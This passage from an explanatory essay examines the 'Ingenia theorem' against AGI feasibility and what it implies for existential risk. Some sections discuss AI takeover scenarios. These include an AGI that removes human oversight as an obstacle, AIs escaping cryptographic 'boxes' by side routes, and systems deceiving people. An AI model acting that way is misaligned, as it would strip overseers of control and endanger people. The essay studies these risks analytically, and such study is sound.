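The answer does less to defend the prediction about AGI. Evolution cannot have searched blindly. Suppose $10^{40}$ organisms have lived, each with a different genome. They could have tested every string of 132 bits, but the human genome holds about six billion bits. Natural selection reached human minds because small improvements could accumulate, so its search had helpful structure. The theorem leaves open whether the search for AGI does too.

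### How the theorem compares with other sceptical arguments

The taxonomy, which Guerzhoy presented at a 2026 workshop on philosophy and machine learning, sorts arguments for doubting language models by the kind of limit they assert:

- No computer program can produce human-level language. Guerzhoy places here Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems.
- A program could do it but would take too long to run. The philosopher Jerry Fodor suggested something like this when he argued that human-level thought requires solving the "frame problem", which is roughly the problem of working out what a new piece of information changes and what it leaves alone.
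- An efficient program exists, but language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data.
- Language models cannot even represent such a program, as critics imply when they compare the models to n-grams.
- Producing language is not a computation at all, so the whole attempt rests on a category error.

Guerzhoy treats the Ingenia theorem as a prime example of the argument from learnability. He finds that many other sceptical arguments are also arguments from learnability, even when they seem to be about something else. He credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating theirs precisely, because that precision let him find the gap.

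Guerzhoy concludes that even the arguments that can be put into mathematical form are "far from admitting proof". In most cases, either cognitive science is not advanced enough to define the task or the available theorems cover only the worst case. The Ingenia theorem has both problems. Guerzhoy had already criticised the paper before he classified it, so his taxonomy is not independent support for his critique. Without a definition of the task, it is also hard to prove that a machine has reached human level. He expects that if such a system ever appears, people will see it demonstrated before anyone proves that it is human-level.

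## What the result means for existential risk and for capable systems unlike humans

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The main text of the 2024 paper makes no argument about it. Van Rooij and colleagues concentrate on the harm to cognitive science and write that others have dealt thoroughly with the societal problems around AI. They come closest to the subject when they link AI to authoritarian and white supremacist goals and cite, among other works, *The TESCREAL bundle* by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. That paper criticises a group of movements from which much of the concern about extinction from AI comes, including longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority.

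A reader of the paper might still draw a conclusion about risk:

1. AI could cause an existential catastrophe only if someone built AGI.
2. Nobody can feasibly build AGI.
3. So AI poses no existential risk, and people who warn of one are either mistaken or promoting the technology.

This reasoning works only if "AGI" means the same thing in both premises. Rich and her co-authors use the term for a system with human-like or human-level cognition. Most people who warn of catastrophe mean a system more capable than humans, whether or not it resembles them.

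### Warnings of extinction as hype

Some critics of the AI industry treat predictions of AGI and warnings of extinction as one phenomenon. Monroe writes that the two go "hand in glove" and that the boosters and the "doomers" are often the same people. He names van Rooij and Guest among the researchers who face a growing number of online attacks, but he doesn't mention their theorem. He expects the AI boom to end for material reasons, such as local resistance to data centres and the US war on Iran, which affects supplies of fuel and plastics.

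In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Grba (2025) argues at greater length that leading AI companies warn about the dangers of AGI and then say that only prominent companies with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it. In his view, this helps them gain power over policy and draws attention away from the harm AI systems already do. He also thinks nobody can reliably forecast superintelligence, because intelligence has no precise definition and nothing comparable has happened before.

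Grba does not rely on the theorem either, and it would fit his argument badly because he doubts computationalism, which Rich and her co-authors grant. His point that nobody can predict whether AGI will arrive also counts against confident claims that it won't, as well as confident claims that it will.

A warning about existential risk from AI can be true even if a company benefits from it, and the concern predates current AI products. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* traces it back to at least 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had no AI product to sell, raised it together with several AI researchers.

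### Whether catastrophe requires AGI

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, describes three ways in which AI might lead to a global catastrophe. The review takes them from work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues:

- People use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI contributes to the escalation of a conflict.
- AI speeds up other sciences, such as bioscience, faster than people can understand or govern the results.
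- Developers build AGI and lose control of it.

Only the last of these requires AGI. It is also the one that researchers discuss most and connect most directly with extinction, so a proof that AGI is infeasible would still matter a great deal. But the AGI in this scenario would not have to think or behave like a person. The review describes it as autonomous and superhuman at thinking and strategic planning, and it might remove human oversight because oversight was an obstacle to its goal.

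The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments is even more explicit. It asked, as quoted by Brookings, whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A proof that nobody can build a human-like mind would not answer that question.

### Human-likeness and competence

The theorem's success condition counts a response as correct if a human might have given it, whether or not the response achieves anything, so a chess program that blundered the way beginners do would pass. Suppose that each chess position allows 30 moves and that people might play five of them. Choosing at random would produce a human-like move about 17% of the time. An engine that played a winning move no human would choose in nine positions out of ten, and a human-like move in the tenth, could beat every player in the world. It would still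 fail the condition, because its moves would be human-like only 10% of the time, which is less often than random choice.

Real chess engines often choose moves that strong players would also consider, so they might well pass. Van Rooij and colleagues also consider chess too narrow for their result to cover, so the example only illustrates what the condition measures. The same thing can happen in open-ended reasoning. For an unsolved mathematics problem, human-like responses include a failed attempt and "I don't know". A correct proof might not be among them, but it would be correct however a machine found it, and the same would be true of a working design for a weapon.

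The authors' best answer is that a system would need more than narrow skills to take control from people. It would have to reason, plan and solve problems in situations nobody had prepared it for. Van Rooij and colleagues say their argument also covers broad capacities such as reasoning and problem-solving. If no feasible method can produce these capacities, then none can produce a system able to take control from people.

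However, Rich and co-authors discuss the modelling of *human* reasoning and problem-solving. A system could reason about any subject without making the inferences that people make, just as an aircraft can fly anywhere without flapping its wings. The authors would need a theorem about competence to rule out such a system.

One can try to get that theorem by changing the definition. Let $C_s$ be the set of behaviours that achieve some goal in situation $s$, and put it in place of $B_s$, the set of human-like behaviours. An algorithm now succeeds if

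$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}[A(s) \in C_s] \;-\; \frac{|C_s|}{|B|} \;\ge\; \epsilon(n).$$

The proof is the same, except that the bit $y$ in Perfect-vs-Chance now stands for the competent response instead of a human's. So, under the same assumptions, no efficient method learns competent behaviour for every efficiently sampleable distribution.

But this version applies to every skill a machine could learn, including the image tasks that machines already do, and Guerzhoy's objection to the original theorem applies to it too. So the theorem covers capable systems unlike humans only if $B_s$ means competent behaviour rather than human-like behaviour. On that reading, using the theorem to infer what real systems can't do would also rule out things that machines can do.

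Dr. Ingenia's examples show only what people do, but developers who want competence can also use other information. They can let a system try something and then check whether it worked, for instance whether it won the game or whether the computer program it wrote passed the tests. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. A system can therefore surpass the people who built it without first learning to imitate them, although checking does not make every problem easy, as satisfiability shows.

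Whether machines can learn enough about the physical world to be dangerous is then partly an empirical question, which complexity theory alone cannot settle. Guerzhoy says that the success of induction, the practice of inferring general rules from particular cases, is a contingent fact about our universe, so anyone who denies that machines can learn to predict physical processes needs evidence about the universe. He thinks the history of physics provides some relevant evidence.

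Human behaviour becomes relevant again if a system has to deceive or persuade people, because it then has to predict them. A sound theorem about human behaviour would have the most bearing on this part of the loss-of-control scenario. But the system would still need much less than a general model of human cognition. A fraudster, for example, has to judge whether a victim will send the money, but does not have to know how the victim would play chess or write the ending of a novel.

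### Harm from decoys

If Rich and co-authors are right that existing systems are decoys, one kind of risk increases, because people tend to trust a system that seems human-like and may give it work in which its unexpected errors are dangerous. Suppose a military warning system handles 100 alerts a day and misjudges one in 10,000. It will make a mistake about once every 100 days, and a single mistake could be enough to escalate a crisis. Grba, who regards superintelligence as a mere assumption, still finds it plausible that engineers might irreversibly hand critical tasks to systems they cannot adequately control.

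### Complexity theory as a limit on AI

No prominent AI safety researcher appears to have published a direct reply to the theorem. Programmers did discuss the paper on the technology forum Hacker News, where the thread *AGI is far from inevitable* drew 257 comments. One commenter called it "a dumb paper" and objected to its remarks about white supremacy and the replacement of women, but the proof does not depend on those remarks.

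Writers on AI risk have, however, discussed whether complexity theory limits AI in general. The most detailed treatment is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. It responds to the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, not to van Rooij and colleagues. Naam argued that designing better minds probably gets harder so quickly that an AI could not rapidly improve itself into a "godlike" intelligence. Gwern reconstructs the general argument as saying that most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and therefore gains only slightly more, which makes the long-term consequences small.

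Gwern rejects nearly every step of this argument. Hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, and an agent can often manage without them. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly becomes useful once someone paints lines on the floor for it to follow.

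Small advantages can also add up. In 2016 the leading chess program, Komodo, had a rating of 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If there are no draws, that becomes a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Gwern makes a similar point about brains. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before, humans came to dominate the planet.

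The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, applies this to the fear of a takeover. He argues that to defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", with imperfect shortcuts that worked better than ours, and would not have to solve every NP problem efficiently.

These arguments show that hardness results do not guarantee safety, but they do not show that AI will become powerful. Gwern accepts that computing resources might limit AI and says that establishing such a limit would take a much more detailed analysis, linking resources to performance on real tasks and then to economic or military outcomes. The essay also does not address part of the 2024 paper. Naam and Myhrvold mainly asked how much a capable AI could achieve, whereas van Rooij and colleagues deny that anyone can build a human-like one. The point about worst cases applies to both arguments.

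The post *10 quick takes about AGI* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, makes the same point more briefly. It was online by 18 August 2023, around the time the preprint of the 2024 paper appeared, and is not a reply to that paper. Its author writes that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human abilities, because a particular problem may have a regularity that a solver can exploit, or the solver may find a way to avoid the problem.

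Cryptography is a practical use of hard problems, so "nothing practical" goes too far. In the discussion below the post, one participant expects that even a superintelligence could not break some encryption, but doubts that this would protect anyone. An AI that could not crack the key to someone's bitcoin wallet might still be able to kill the owner. The participant adds that people who didn't know engineers could design a modern computer chip might have guessed that it would take an intractable amount of trial and error.

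The venture capital firm Pebblebed takes a more hopeful view of the same mathematics. In an essay, it says hard problems can be used to build boxes "that no intelligence can escape", and argues that AIs will often run into such problems even if nobody builds a box. This could help where designers control the problem, as they do in cryptography. But an AI might escape a box without solving the hard problem. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got around encryption by implanting hardware in computers, stealing keys and tapping cables. The difficulty of the underlying mathematics was often among the least important factors.

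Intractability also supports a more specific objection to the case for existential risk. Some versions of that case assume that an advanced AI will maximise utility, consistently choosing whatever best serves its goals, including taking power when that would help. The research group AI Impacts points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that maximising utility is computationally intractable. Real systems may therefore be "pseudo-agents", which push towards particular goals but don't take every opportunity to advance them. For example, a pseudo-agent that wanted more paperclips might make many of them without ever trying to seize a steel mill.

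This objection does not depend on the Ingenia theorem and would apply even if AGI were easy to build. It weakens the claim that almost any goal would make a powerful AI dangerous. It does not show that pseudo-agents are safe, because humans are also pseudo-agents and have driven many other species to extinction.
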